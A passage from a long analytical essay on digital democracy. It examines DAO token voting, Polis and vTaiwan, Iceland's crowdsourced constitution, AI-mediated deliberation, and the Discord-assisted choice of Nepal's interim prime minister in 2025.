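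Nobody has settled who should vote with tokens that exchanges hold for their customers. In 2022, the exchange Binance registered Uniswap tokens for voting, then withdrew the registration after a public outcry and called it a mistake. Pahari and colleagues propose that exchanges register the tokens and pass the votes back to their customers, much as stockbrokers can for shareholders. This would use delegation to spread power more widely.

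Some DAOs go further and require "staking", which means members must lock up their tokens for a time before they can vote. The aim is to deter takeovers, since an attacker who wrecks the DAO would be stuck with worthless tokens. This seems to work, as none of the DAOs in the sample that use staking has suffered a takeover by someone who bought up tokens. But most people don't want to lock up their money for years, so they hand their tokens to an intermediary. The intermediary locks up the tokens, passes on most of the income, and gives the owners a substitute token they can sell at any time, but it keeps the votes.

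| DAO | Longest lock-up | Intermediary | Intermediary's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 4 years | Convex | 53% |
| Frax | 4 years | Convex | 46% |
| Angle | 4 years | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Balancer | 1 year | Aura | 65% |

A rule meant to prevent hostile majorities has given one intermediary an outright majority in three of these DAOs. The owners did not choose this intermediary to represent them, and most were presumably thinking about income.

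Delegation can concentrate power even without differences in wealth. All members of the Pirate Party began with equal votes, so the super-voters got all their extra power from delegation. The result was a steep hierarchy that changed about 15% of decisions. In DAOs, delegation usually comes on top of a much larger inequality that money and absence have already produced. Long chains of delegation cannot explain the concentration of power in these DAOs, because delegates generally cannot pass votes on.

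### Who delegates, and to whom?

Whether delegation helps the rich also depends on who uses it. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Hall's *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* reports that holders delegated only about 17% of voting power to others, and that delegates voted on only a third of proposals. Fairly small holders delegated most often. This is a point in favour of delegation, because small holders have little reason to study each proposal, and pooling their votes gives them some weight against large investors.

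However, people who already voted often were more likely to delegate, so delegation did little to bring in those who took no part. Hall also points out that even the most powerful delegates hold a fairly small share of all circulating tokens, and that their share of the votes looks large because so many tokens are never used to vote. In the example of the DAO with 1,000 tokens, the largest delegate has 42% of the active votes but only 8.4% of all tokens. Low participation does explain much of the problem, but the delegate still has just as much power over the result.

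Hall advises the research team of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, which published the summary. a16z also invested early in Uniswap, where delegation looks less like a movement of small holders. Bongaerts and colleagues examined wallets that were among the five largest voters in at least one Uniswap vote. Wallets that controlled fewer tokens of their own received more votes from others, which suggests that delegation was shifting power away from large holders. But the study estimates that delegates with ties to a16z received thousands of times more votes than the rest, presumably because many of the other wallets received almost none. In the eleven binding votes in which a16z took part, its affiliates opposed it only once.

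Bongaerts and colleagues suspect "window dressing", in which a large investor lends votes to friendly delegates to appear less powerful than it is. The delegates may simply have agreed with the investor. Either way, comparing the largest wallets can miss this influence, because delegation here spreads one investor's tokens over several names.

Merit also counted, as people who had made proposals received about 59 times as many delegated votes, mainly if their proposals had succeeded. But holders looking for a delegate are more likely to notice someone who is already powerful, because Tally lists delegates by voting power unless the user chooses otherwise (Messias and Ide, 2025, *Fairness in Token Delegation*). Messias and Ide used language models to infer people's interests from their posts in the forums of 14 DAOs, and found that holders' delegations often did not match their stated interests.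 The method covers only people whose forum names the researchers could link to a wallet. Most forum users post once and never return, so those who do return may be unusual.

### Is this worse than a company or a parliament?

Defenders of online voting can fairly say that their systems at least show where the power is. Nobody could draw up a table like the one for the 52 DAOs for a party whose leaders settle matters by telephone. This meets part of Freeman's demand. But a blockchain shows which wallet voted, not who owns it, and Bongaerts and colleagues had to gather much of their information about the delegates by hand. Public delegations also let anyone who bribes or threatens a voter check that the voter has obeyed, as Li and Pournaras point out.

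Members can also withdraw their delegations, which ordinary voters cannot do between elections, but this is harder in a DAO than in LiquidFeedback. In Uniswap a holder has to pay a transaction fee to take her votes back, and doing so doesn't affect a ballot already under way, because the program uses the distribution of votes at the time the ballot opened. People who have handed their tokens to a staking intermediary usually cannot recover them and can only sell the substitute tokens, often at a large discount. Members also cannot use withdrawal to take votes away from a large investor who owns the tokens.

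Ordinary companies also give more votes to people with more money, and few people find this scandalous. The comparison is reasonable for a business that runs on a blockchain, but DAOs do not always have a company's safeguards. For example, a company cannot vote with shares it holds in itself, and its employees usually cannot vote with shares they have not yet earned. Pahari and colleagues found that treasury tokens had been able to register for voting in one DAO, and unearned tokens in five. In 19 of the 48 DAOs, the rules set no limit on how many new tokens could be created, so existing holders had no guarantee that their share of the votes would not shrink.

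Parliaments concentrate power as well. In a chamber of 650 members, any ten have about 1.5% of the votes, but a prime minister with a loyal majority can count on more than half. Millions of people with one vote each elected that majority, and they can remove it at the next election. When a large token holder has bought a majority, small holders who dislike how he uses it can do little except sell their tokens and leave.

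## Can online deliberation make decisions for a whole population?

Members of Italy's Five Star Movement voted often, but on questions their leaders had written. Designers of online deliberation want participants to write the proposals themselves and to find the ones that opposing camps can accept. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, explains the appeal in GovInsider's *Taiwan’s first digital minister on building a trustworthy public system*. Tang says democracy's biggest "bug" is its low bandwidth, because elections collect the public's views only once every few years.

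### How Polis finds agreement

The best-known tool for the job is Polis, an open-source program that dates from 2012. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*, a description by the nonprofit behind the program, covers the basic procedure:

1. The organiser opens a topic with some short statements, each under 140 characters.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anybody else's.
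3. The program keeps the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty, because few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
4. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike appear close together.
5. It divides the people on the map into between two and five opinion groups.
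6. It scores each statement by how much support it has in every group.

The program calculates (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2) for each group and multiplies the results to get the score, as the project explains in *Group Informed Consensus*. The added 1 and 2 give a group that has not voted yet a value of one half, and they keep two or three early votes from looking like certainty.

Suppose there are two groups of ten. If eight people in one group and six in the other back a statement, it scores 9/12 × 7/12 = 0.44. A statement with the support of all ten in the first group and only one in the second scores 11/12 × 2/12 = 0.15. In a plain count these two would be fairly close, at 14 votes and 11. The difference from majority voting is greater when the groups are unequal:

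| Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 10 | Share of all participants who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 92% | 0.17 |
| 70 | 7 | 70% | 0.46 |

The developers want even a small group that is united against a statement to be able to block it, so that a large group cannot simply have its way. The score is therefore good for finding where negotiations could start, but less useful for decisions in which somebody has to lose.

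Vague statements also attract broad agreement. The owners of an apartment building would all agree that the roof should not leak, but that doesn't settle who pays for the repair. Agreement is also common on Polis in general. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed votes from 119 Polis conversations and found that about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

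### What the software and the organiser decide

The score depends on the groups, which are less certain than they appear on the map. Polis updates its map as votes come in, starting each time from the previous version, so the final groups depend partly on how the conversation developed. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got the same number as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, more groups in 33, and fewer in nine. Gelauff does not say which number is better, but participants who read that "the public fell into two camps" should know that the same votes might have produced four.

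Davide Grossi points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) that the method for drawing the map was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that some people may be placed in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

Polis also controls which statements people see. Under its usual formula, a statement that ten out of ten people have agreed with gets 121 times the weight of an equally divisive one that ten out of ten have rejected, so it is far more likely to appear next. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a programming error switched this weighting off, and every statement was equally likely to appear. Gelauff could find the error because anyone can read the code, which is a good argument for open code. But the published data rarely show when moderators acted or when the program redrew its map, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from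 these data.

Organisers also have influence. They typically wrote 23 statements before the first participant voted. Overall, they rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted, though a few large conversations raise that figure and the typical organiser rejected far fewer. Some rejections surely removed duplicates or abuse, but Polis does not notify people when a moderator rejects their statement.

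### Taiwan's experiment

Taiwan has the longest record of using Polis on national questions. In 2014 students and activists occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. Afterwards the government invited them to build a platform for consulting the public, and g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, set up vTaiwan.

Its first big case, in August 2015, was whether Uber drivers should have to follow the same rules as taxi drivers. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reports that more than 4,500 people voted on 145 statements. Other accounts give lower numbers, the lowest being 3,000 in Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. The organisers wrote in the original notice, *UberX 自用車載客*, that they were looking for points of agreement between different groups and that the map was not a headcount.

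Participants soon split into a group that favoured Uber and one about twice as large that opposed it. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), people then began writing statements that could win votes from both sides, about matters such as safety and insurance. Nearly everyone supported the final seven, which included calls for "a fair regulatory regime", for private passenger vehicles to be registered, and for drivers to be allowed to work for several fleets. Tang took the list into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted rules along those lines.

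The dispute continued past the point where most accounts stop. Uber suspended its service for two months in 2017 after mounting fines, and returned by working with licensed car rental companies, as Fortune (2017) reported. In June 2019 the transport ministry overturned that arrangement by requiring rental cars to charge by the hour or day and return to the garage after each trip. AmCham Taiwan's *Uber on the Brink Again in Taiwan* (2019) blames pressure from the taxi industry, though AmCham is a business chamber and sympathetic to Uber. The ministry announced that it would start fining drivers that December, according to the Taipei Times (2019), and Uber in effect had to join a government programme for taxis.

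It is debatable whether this went against the consultation, since a taxi programme that includes Uber might be the level playing field that people had asked for. But the ministry could change the rules without going back to the 4,500 participants, so it still held the power to decide.

The alcohol case is clearer. Taiwan's finance ministry had spent about four years trying to legalise online alcohol sales. In March 2016, about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan, and within weeks they agreed on a plan to limit the number of sellers, require payment by credit card, and have buyers collect their orders at convenience stores so that children could not easily buy alcohol. The government put the plan into a bill. Then a new president took office and withdrew all pending bills, and the government never reintroduced this one.

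vTaiwan's record is therefore easy to overstate. g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* gives 26 cases by February 2018, of which 80% led to "some decisive government action". Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit the platform with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, which appears to turn cases into laws. The number had also stopped growing. In an interview on archive.tw (2020), Tang confirmed that it was still 26, although parliament had since passed a few of the drafts.

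The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, stresses in *vTaiwan* that officials from the responsible agencies had to take part. They could still reject the result. Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that the government could also refuse to discuss a topic on vTaiwan at all. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that volunteers now run the platform without direct government support. Taiwan has more than 23 million inhabitants, but when vTaiwan helped to gather views on a national AI law in December 2024, 104 people voted online and 44 came to the workshop.

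vTaiwan improved the way ministries prepared some rules, mostly for the digital economy. It helped most where officials were stuck and had no strong wish of their own.

### Iceland's constitution

Iceland's parliament came closer to giving up a real power when it let citizens draft a new constitution after the country's banks collapsed in 2008. In November 2010, 950 people, mostly chosen at random, met for a day to discuss the values it should contain. Voters then elected 25 drafters from more than 500 candidates, though turnout was only about 36%. The Supreme Court annulled the election over procedural faults, so parliament appointed the winners to a council, and all but one accepted.

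The council worked for four months in 2011 and posted its drafts online as it went. The public sent in about 3,600 comments and more than 300 formal suggestions. Twenty-five people wrote the text, although newspapers around the world called it a crowdsourced constitution. But the political scientist Alexander Hudson later traced the suggestions in *When Does Public Participation Make a Difference?* (2018) and found that nearly one in ten had changed the draft.

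In a referendum in October 2012, about two-thirds of voters wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution. Turnout was about 49%. The referendum was only advisory, and the existing constitution required two successive parliaments, with an election between them, to approve any change. The sitting parliament broke up in 2013 without a final vote on the draft, and the parties that won the election dropped it.

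If the draft had passed, citizens would have replaced parliament in one of its most important functions, at least once. But parliament had delegated only the drafting and kept the power to decide. Supporters can fairly blame Iceland's amendment rules and party politics rather than the online part of the process, which worked quite well. Any plan to replace a parliament by legal means, however, has to overcome the same obstacles.

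### A county asks its residents

Governments still use Polis for less ambitious purposes. Gelauff lists recent versions for Britain's Department for Education and for a state office in Hawaii. One of the largest recent uses was in Warren County, Kentucky, which asked residents in February and March 2025 what they wanted the Bowling Green area to be like in 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part, writing about 4,000 statements and casting more than a million votes. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped summarise the results.

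The turnout is impressive for a county of roughly 140,000 people, but participants cast only about 130 votes each on average, so the average person judged around 3% of the statements. The results went into the county's long-term planning, and officials could choose which ideas to pursue. This was a clear improvement, as the county learned much more than it would have from a public meeting on a weekday evening, and no official lost any authority.

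### Can a machine write the compromise?

Polis finds agreement only on statements that somebody has already written. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published a system that writes new statements. They called it the "Habermas Machine", after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group first wrote down an opinion on a question. A language model turned these opinions into several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then picked a winner from the predicted rankings. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

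The experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the machine's statements higher than human mediators' for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's version, a modest lead. The human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority, and in a test modelled on a citizens' assembly, the groups moved closer together.

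Later work has been more mixed. In a survey, 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation when AI, rather than people, handled tasks such as moderating. The drop was larger among those who already distrusted AI. Unlike the British participants, they did not see any AI output, and they might have changed their minds after trying it. But if sceptics are put off before the deliberation starts, it will include fewer of their views.

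Gelauff describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a voting-theory algorithm's summary of a debate than by the one from Polis. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) also concentrates on voting, and looks for a rule for the voting step in the Habermas Machine that guarantees minorities some influence in every possible group, so that they can at least avoid the statements they dislike most. An average success rate in an experiment does not guarantee that minorities will have this influence in every group.

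The scholar Volpe argues that a machine built to maximise agreement may hinder deliberation, because people should be free to argue without anyone steering them towards consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) partly answers this objection by suggesting that the system could also write a statement such as "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would give the next discussion an agenda. An assembly would still have to settle Y by a vote.

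*Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with a perfect mediator, people still have a lot of work to do in reading the statements, responding and coming back for the next round. It proposes that AI representatives do this work for each citizen.

### A party that listens with software

Japan's Team Mirai ("Team Future") has taken digital participation into parliament. Its founder, Takahiro Anno, is an AI engineer and science fiction writer. The party collects comments from large numbers of people and uses AI to sort and summarise them, a practice it calls "broad listening". It also put its manifesto online for anyone to propose amendments, and provided an AI program to help people turn a complaint into a draft. In 2025 Anno won a seat in the upper house and the party took more than 2% of the national vote. In a conversation on archive.tw (2025), Tang described the party's platform as essentially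 that of *Plurality*, a book Tang co-wrote.

HuffPost Korea reports that Team Mirai won 11 seats in the lower house in 2026, a surprise for such a new party. The house has 465 members, so the party needs other parties' votes to change any law. In a July interview covered in News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*, Anno said that AI could change society, including the role of government, at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

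So far, the main change has been in how one party, Team Mirai, consults the public. Sweden's Demoex went further by requiring its councillor to vote as its members' polls directed. Team Mirai asks for advice but makes its own decisions, and voters who think it listened badly can vote it out at the next election. This improves representation but still relies on elected politicians. The party's success is nonetheless good news for digital participation, because it can keep using its methods without a minister's permission, whereas vTaiwan lost much of its influence when the government lost interest.

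### Who takes part, and who has to listen?

None of these online consultations measured what a whole population thinks. People chose whether to join, and those with time, education and confidence with computers were more likely to do so. Bertelsmann Stiftung gives this as a reason vTaiwan mainly handled digital policy. A larger turnout does not make a self-selected group representative. The biggest conversation in Gelauff's collection had more than 33,000 participants, but they were early supporters of Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement.

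The usual response to self-selection is to invite people at random. The Swiss city of Winterthur does this for its *Kultur Komitee*, which distributes arts funding. For the 2023/24 round, the organisers invited 300 people and 37 accepted, so self-selection affected who took part. But the 35 who attended the final meeting were between 20 and 82 years old, and eight were born abroad, a wider range than an open website on arts funding would probably attract.

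The members also had real power over 381,500 Swiss francs. They voted online on 56 shortlisted projects, then met to divide the money. They spent half of it through the Method of Equal Shares, a rule that gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects she voted for. If each voter had 10,000 francs, for example, four supporters could fund a project costing 20,000 by paying 5,000 each. This protects minority tastes, because a majority cannot spend other people's shares. The members allocated the other half by discussion. For this one task, the committee replaced the officials or experts who would normally award the grants, though it did not have to raise the money or force anyone to pay.

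Most consultations lack even this limited authority. Jason Hsu, a legislator who helped to start vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Taiwan's government has a second platform, Join, which places a stronger obligation on agencies. If a petition gets 5,000 signatures, the responsible agency has to explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal. A group of businesswomen collected 6,100 signatures on Join in two weeks and got a ban on menstrual cups lifted. By June 2022, however, only 289 of 13,853 proposals had reached the threshold, and agencies can still reject those that do.

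A trigger that forces a public vote, as in Switzerland, gives citizens more power. But the more a signature or a statement can achieve, the stronger the incentive to fake them. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where AI drafts a citizens' initiative on mass deportation, organises the signatures within days, and fills online forums with invented supporters. AI already makes each of these steps easier. Altman proposes watermarks for AI-written material, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. Watermarks seem the weakest proposal, because a campaign that wants to deceive people can use a model that doesn't add them.

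Polis's scoring gives some protection against such floods. A thousand fake participants who vote alike will probably end up in a single group, so they cannot give a statement a high score if the other groups reject it. But they can block a statement that the other groups support. If 80 people in each of two groups of 100 support a statement, it scores 0.63. If 20 fake participants then join and all reject it, and the program puts them in a group of their own, the score drops to 0.03. Polis usually recognises people by a cookie in their browser, which makes it easy to join but also easy to join more than once. An organiser can demand proof of identity, which reduces turnout and privacy somewhat, or can screen every statement before it appears. Screening would keep out much machine-written text, but it would not stop fake votes, and it gives the organiser still more control over the question.

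## Can movements organised online replace a government?

Protest movements organised online may be able to force a minister out of office, whereas a ministry can ignore an online consultation if it dislikes the result. On 10 September 2025, a day after rioters set fire to Nepal's parliament, tens of thousands of people gathered on Discord, a chat service, to discuss who should be the next prime minister. They settled on Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, and the president appointed her two days later.

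Replacing a government can mean replacing the people in office or the offices themselves. Crowds have removed the people in office many times without changing the offices. A movement that wants to do more has to bring people onto the streets, force the government from office, and then govern. Online organising clearly helps with the first task, but its record on the other two is much weaker.

### Bringing people out

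In the traditional account of protest, an organisation such as a union or party has to overcome the collective action problem by recruiting members, persuading them to accept a common programme and giving them reasons to turn up. In *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012), the political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg argued that many recent protests had worked differently. Somebody shares a slogan or picture, such as "We are the 99 percent" from the Occupy protests of 2011, and friends adapt it to their own lives and pass their versions on. Bennett and Segerberg call this connective action. It reduces the temptation to free-ride, because people like expressing themselves and contributing takes little effort.

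If an owner in the apartment building posts a photograph of the damp patch on her ceiling, her neighbours may post their own. By evening, forty people could be in the courtyard demanding a new roof, but none of them would have paid for it yet.

Proving that technology causes protest is difficult because people in discontented cities may be more likely both to join social networks and to demonstrate. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova addressed this problem by using chance differences in how early cities adopted VK, Russia's largest social network. VK's founder had studied at Saint Petersburg State University, and many of the first users were his fellow students, whose friends at home then joined. VK therefore spread earlier in cities that happened to send students there during his years than in cities that had sent them a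 few years before or after.

The researchers used this head start to study the protests against electoral fraud in December 2011. A 10% increase in the number of VK users raised the probability of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK probably made it easier for people who were already angry to coordinate. It does not seem to have turned people against the government, because support for the government was higher where VK had spread further. Cities whose users were divided between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, which fits the coordination explanation. The effect appeared only in large cities.

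In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied mobile phone coverage and protest across Africa from 1998 to 2012. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in places with frequent storms, and they used this difference to separate the effect of phones from that of local politics. Phones increased protest only during economic downturns, which suggests that they amplify existing grievances. People with phones reacted more strongly both to bad economic news and to their neighbours' decision to protest.

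Both studies measure participation, which is not the same as success. Three months after the Russian protests, Vladimir Putin won the presidential election.

### What easy mobilisation leaves out

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that movements used to gain strength from the slow work of organising a protest. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, a sound system and food for about a quarter of a million people. In the process they learned how to make decisions together and whom to trust, and a government watching them could tell that they were capable of much more than one march. A movement that fills a square within days through social media may look just as strong, but it has skipped this stage and has not learned how to agree on anything difficult.

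Tufekci uses the term "tactical freeze" for when a movement keeps repeating the tactic that first brought people together because nobody has the authority to negotiate or change course. In 2013, protesters occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul to stop a building project. When the Turkish government agreed to talks, the occupiers had no accepted way to decide who should go and what they could concede.

The comparison with 1963 is not entirely fair, since the civil rights movement also had churches, unions and courts. A broader test would compare many movements over time. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, has counted 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. About half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that the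 success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010, reaching 65% in the 1990s, but fell below 34% in the 2010s.

The timing fits Tufekci's argument, and Chenoweth considers digital organising one of the causes, but there are several others. Campaigns have become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% in the 2010s. Movements also rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, which put more pressure on a government. More of them have violent fringes, which scare off supporters and give the police an excuse to crack down. Governments have also learned from one another how to divide and outlast their opponents.

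The success rate of armed campaigns has also fallen, to less than a tenth in the 2010s, and hardly anyone blames social media for that. So at least part of the decline is probably due to governments getting better at surviving.

Easier mobilisation could also lower the success rate without making any movement weaker. Suppose ten well-prepared campaigns start in one decade and six succeed. In the next decade, the same ten start and six succeed again, but there are also ten hasty campaigns that could not have started without the internet, and two of those succeed. The success rate has dropped from 60% to 40%, although more governments have fallen. There were a record number of nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, so this may well be part of the explanation.

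### How Nepal's government fell

Events in Nepal began much as Bennett and Segerberg would have expected. In the summer of 2025, young Nepalis shared videos that contrasted the luxuries of politicians' children with ordinary people's lives. On 4 September the government of K.P. Sharma Oli banned 26 social media and messaging services, saying they had failed to register. Many people thought the government wanted to silence them. Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord* quotes Tanuja Pandey, one of the organisers of the protest that followed: "It wasn’t a deep political awakening at first, it was an algorithm."

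The organisers planned the protest largely on Discord. Reports differ on whether the ban covered Discord, but many people were using software to get round the ban. The organisers rehearsed for two days and tried out slogans on AI chatbots. The movement was leaderless on purpose, and its messages were inconsistent as a result. Posts gave different starting times. Some accounts reminded people to bring sunblock, while others explained how to make petrol bombs.

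The authorities expected about 8,000 people on 8 September. *Nepal's Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* (Gyawali, 2026) puts the crowd at 30,000. Protesters broke through a police barrier near parliament, the police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. On 9 September larger crowds, by then of all ages, burned parliament, the Supreme Court and other public buildings, and Oli resigned. The two days of protests left 77 people dead, according to *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (IANS, 2026).

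Oli resigned under pressure from his security chiefs as well as the protesters. Pokharel (2025), in *How Nepali Army stabilised situation and ushered in a new prime minister*, reports that the army chief, Ashok Raj Sigdel, and the heads of the other security services agreed not to use force against protesters on the second day and decided to ask for Oli's resignation. Oli refused at first, and they needed several meetings to persuade him. The protesters created the crisis, but they might not have brought down the government if the security chiefs had stood by it.

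For nearly nine hours after the resignation, Nepal had no functioning legal authority. Looting and arson spread, and police abandoned their posts. Thousands of people were in touch online, but they had no way to protect buildings or stop looters. Order began to return when the army took command of security at ten that night.

### The vote on Discord

The best-known discussion about the next prime minister took place on a Discord server called Youth Against Corruption. The server belonged to Hami Nepal, a charity that had started as a volunteer group after the 2015 earthquake and was led by Sudan Gurung, a former DJ. Anyone who raised a virtual hand could speak, and polls ran alongside the debate. The organisers opened a separate fact-checking room, and television channels broadcast parts of the discussion. Setopati, a Nepali news site, reported at the time that the participants agreed on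 Karki after five hours.

Tens of thousands of people listened, but far fewer voted. Gyawali gives these figures for the poll:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Members of the server | 154,300 |
| Votes in the poll | 7,586 |
| Karki's share of the vote | 50% |

Karki received about 3,800 votes in a country of some 30 million people, or roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants. Only about one in twenty of the server's members voted, though the server was still growing and may have had fewer members at the time of the poll.

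Nobody checked who the voters were. They used pseudonyms such as "Ghost" and "Jalebi", and participants included Nepalis abroad and activists from other countries who had come to learn from the discussion. There was good reason for anonymity, since police had just shot dead unarmed protesters, but it left the poll open to a Sybil attack, in which one person votes through many accounts. The server's organisers could not have prevented this or shown afterwards that it had not happened.

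Hami Nepal had considerable influence over the discussion. Only its moderators could post in the server's main channels, according to Brown Political Review's *A Discord Led Democracy*, so they decided what counted as misinformation. In *Leaderless and Logged In* (Chowdhury, 2025), Rutgers University researcher Kiran Garimella suspects that a core group had already chosen Karki and used the server to "stage a public spectacle of ratification". A Nepali scholar told Chowdhury that Hami Nepal used the discussion to legitimise its choice.

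The vote may not have been staged. A civic activist who joined the call noticed that Hami Nepal's members preferred Kathmandu's popular mayor, Balendra Shah, to the winner, though he did not want the interim post. She also thought the debate was authentic, partly because the youth wings of the old parties were not on Discord. But nobody can audit the vote, so it is hard to tell whether it was sincere.

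The movement's informal leaders were of the kind Jo Freeman described. They also bear on Tufekci's argument, because within two days of Oli's fall the apparently leaderless movement had a candidate and somebody to negotiate for her. But it had help from an established organisation whose volunteers had been working together for ten years.

### Who made Karki prime minister?

*Five days, five questions* (Dahal and Neupane, 2026) reconstructs Karki's selection as Nepal's prime minister from official records and interviews with more than 25 people, and locates the centre of events at army headquarters. Many other accounts credit Discord. Chatham House's *Nepal's general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (2026) describes Karki as chosen there, and the Elcano Royal Institute goes further in its headline, *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord*.

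On 9 September Shah publicly urged the protesters to negotiate with the army chief. Talks began that night, and more than 20 representatives of different youth groups came to army headquarters the next day. One of them asked Sigdel whether he was planning a coup. "If we were planning a coup, we wouldn't have called you here," he replied. Om Prakash Aryal, later the interim home minister, said he proposed Karki's name at headquarters. Dahal and Neupane write that the youth representatives then formalised the choice on Discord.

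The order of events is not entirely clear. According to Setopati's report from the evening of 10 September, the Discord group agreed on Karki and sent a team to the army with her name. In either version, the poll did not settle the matter. Outside the gates, other groups that also claimed to speak for young people chanted the names of Shah and Harka Sampang, the mayor of Dharan, and said they would not accept Karki. Soldiers told them to talk it over and come back the next day.

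Shah's support for Karki seems to have mattered more than the vote. Some party politicians wanted to choose a young member of parliament instead, but an official in the president's office told Pokharel that all other options were dropped once Shah backed her. On 11 September, after nearly nine more hours of discussion, the youth representatives formally nominated Karki. Sigdel passed the nomination to President Ram Chandra Paudel.

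Paudel appointed Karki the next day. Nepal's constitution bars former Supreme Court judges from public office, so he relied on Article 61, which sets out the president's duties, and invoked exceptional powers, as International IDEA's *Nepal appoints first female prime minister following violent unrest* (2025) explains. He had wanted to keep parliament, but security officials told him this was no longer possible, and he dissolved it on her recommendation.

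The army brokered the deal and the president gave it legal authority. Discord probably helped Karki's supporters argue that she was the movement's candidate, which was useful when the army chief was looking for someone he could deal with. That is real influence, but the 3,800 Discord votes would have achieved nothing if Sigdel or Paudel had preferred another candidate.

### Governing afterwards

Karki, who took office thanks partly to an online vote, had to govern within the institutions that the protesters had attacked. By December 2025 the Supreme Court, where she had been chief justice, had overturned several of her government's decisions, including the recall of ambassadors and the transfer of the electricity authority's chief (Ghimire, 2025, *Sushila Karki government beset by court decisions*). The court also received 17 petitions concerning her appointment and the end of the old parliament,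 and its speaker told the judges that both were unconstitutional (महरा, 2025, *Speaker's response to Supreme Court*).

Karki's main task was to organise an election, which took place on 5 March 2026. More than 800,000 people registered to vote for the first time, over two-thirds of them from Generation Z. The Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), founded in 2022, won nearly two-thirds of the seats. Its candidate for prime minister, Shah, beat Oli in Oli's own constituency by almost 50,000 votes, about thirteen times the total number of votes Karki had received on Discord.

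Social media still mattered in the campaign. When a teenager too young to vote asked on Reddit how to win over their parents, someone advised them to open their parents' Facebook accounts, block the old parties and follow Shah. But this persuasion was aimed at winning votes in an ordinary election. The Elcano Royal Institute had pointed out soon after Karki's appointment that the movement's leaders would need a party with enough candidates and with organisers in the countryside. Shah got this by joining an existing party. Youth leaders had refused to sit down with that same party during the talks at army headquarters, on the grounds that it was not part of their movement.

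Gurung, who leads Hami Nepal and organised the leaderless protest, also won a seat. On 27 March he became home minister, in charge of one of the state's most powerful departments. He resigned within a month over his share investments and other financial dealings. Shah reappointed him in June after an inquiry found nothing unusual in his landholdings, according to Xinhua's *Sudan Gurung reappointed as Nepal's home minister* (2026). The Kathmandu Post's *Questions unanswered as Sudan Gurung returns to home ministry* (2026) reports that human rights officials do not expect an impartial investigation into their recommendations while Gurung, who is under scrutiny himself, runs the ministry responsible for it.

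The new government has not been especially participatory either. In less than eight months it issued 13 ordinances, which are decrees meant for urgent matters when parliament is not sitting, and asked the president to approve two more. The Kathmandu Post's *Balendra Shah administration goes fast with ordinances* (2026) points out that the government could have used its majority to pass most laws in the normal way. By December, critics were asking whether Shah respected democratic institutions and constitutional safeguards enough, a concern discussed in The Kathmandu Post's *Move fast and break things* (2026).

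The people who suffered most for the change have reason to be disappointed. The Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal’s politics* (2026) describes Rakesh Mahato, 25, whom police shot on the first day of the protests and who was still in hospital a year later. Injured protesters and bereaved families say the government has not kept its promises of medical care and jobs.

Still, voters peacefully removed a political class that had governed for decades. Protesters who only wanted new leaders and an early election got both. But Nepal still has a prime minister, a parliament, courts and a police force, and the Discord server has no formal power over any of them.

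### Madagascar and Morocco

Young people in two African countries began similar protests later the same month, and the results depended heavily on the army and the head of state.

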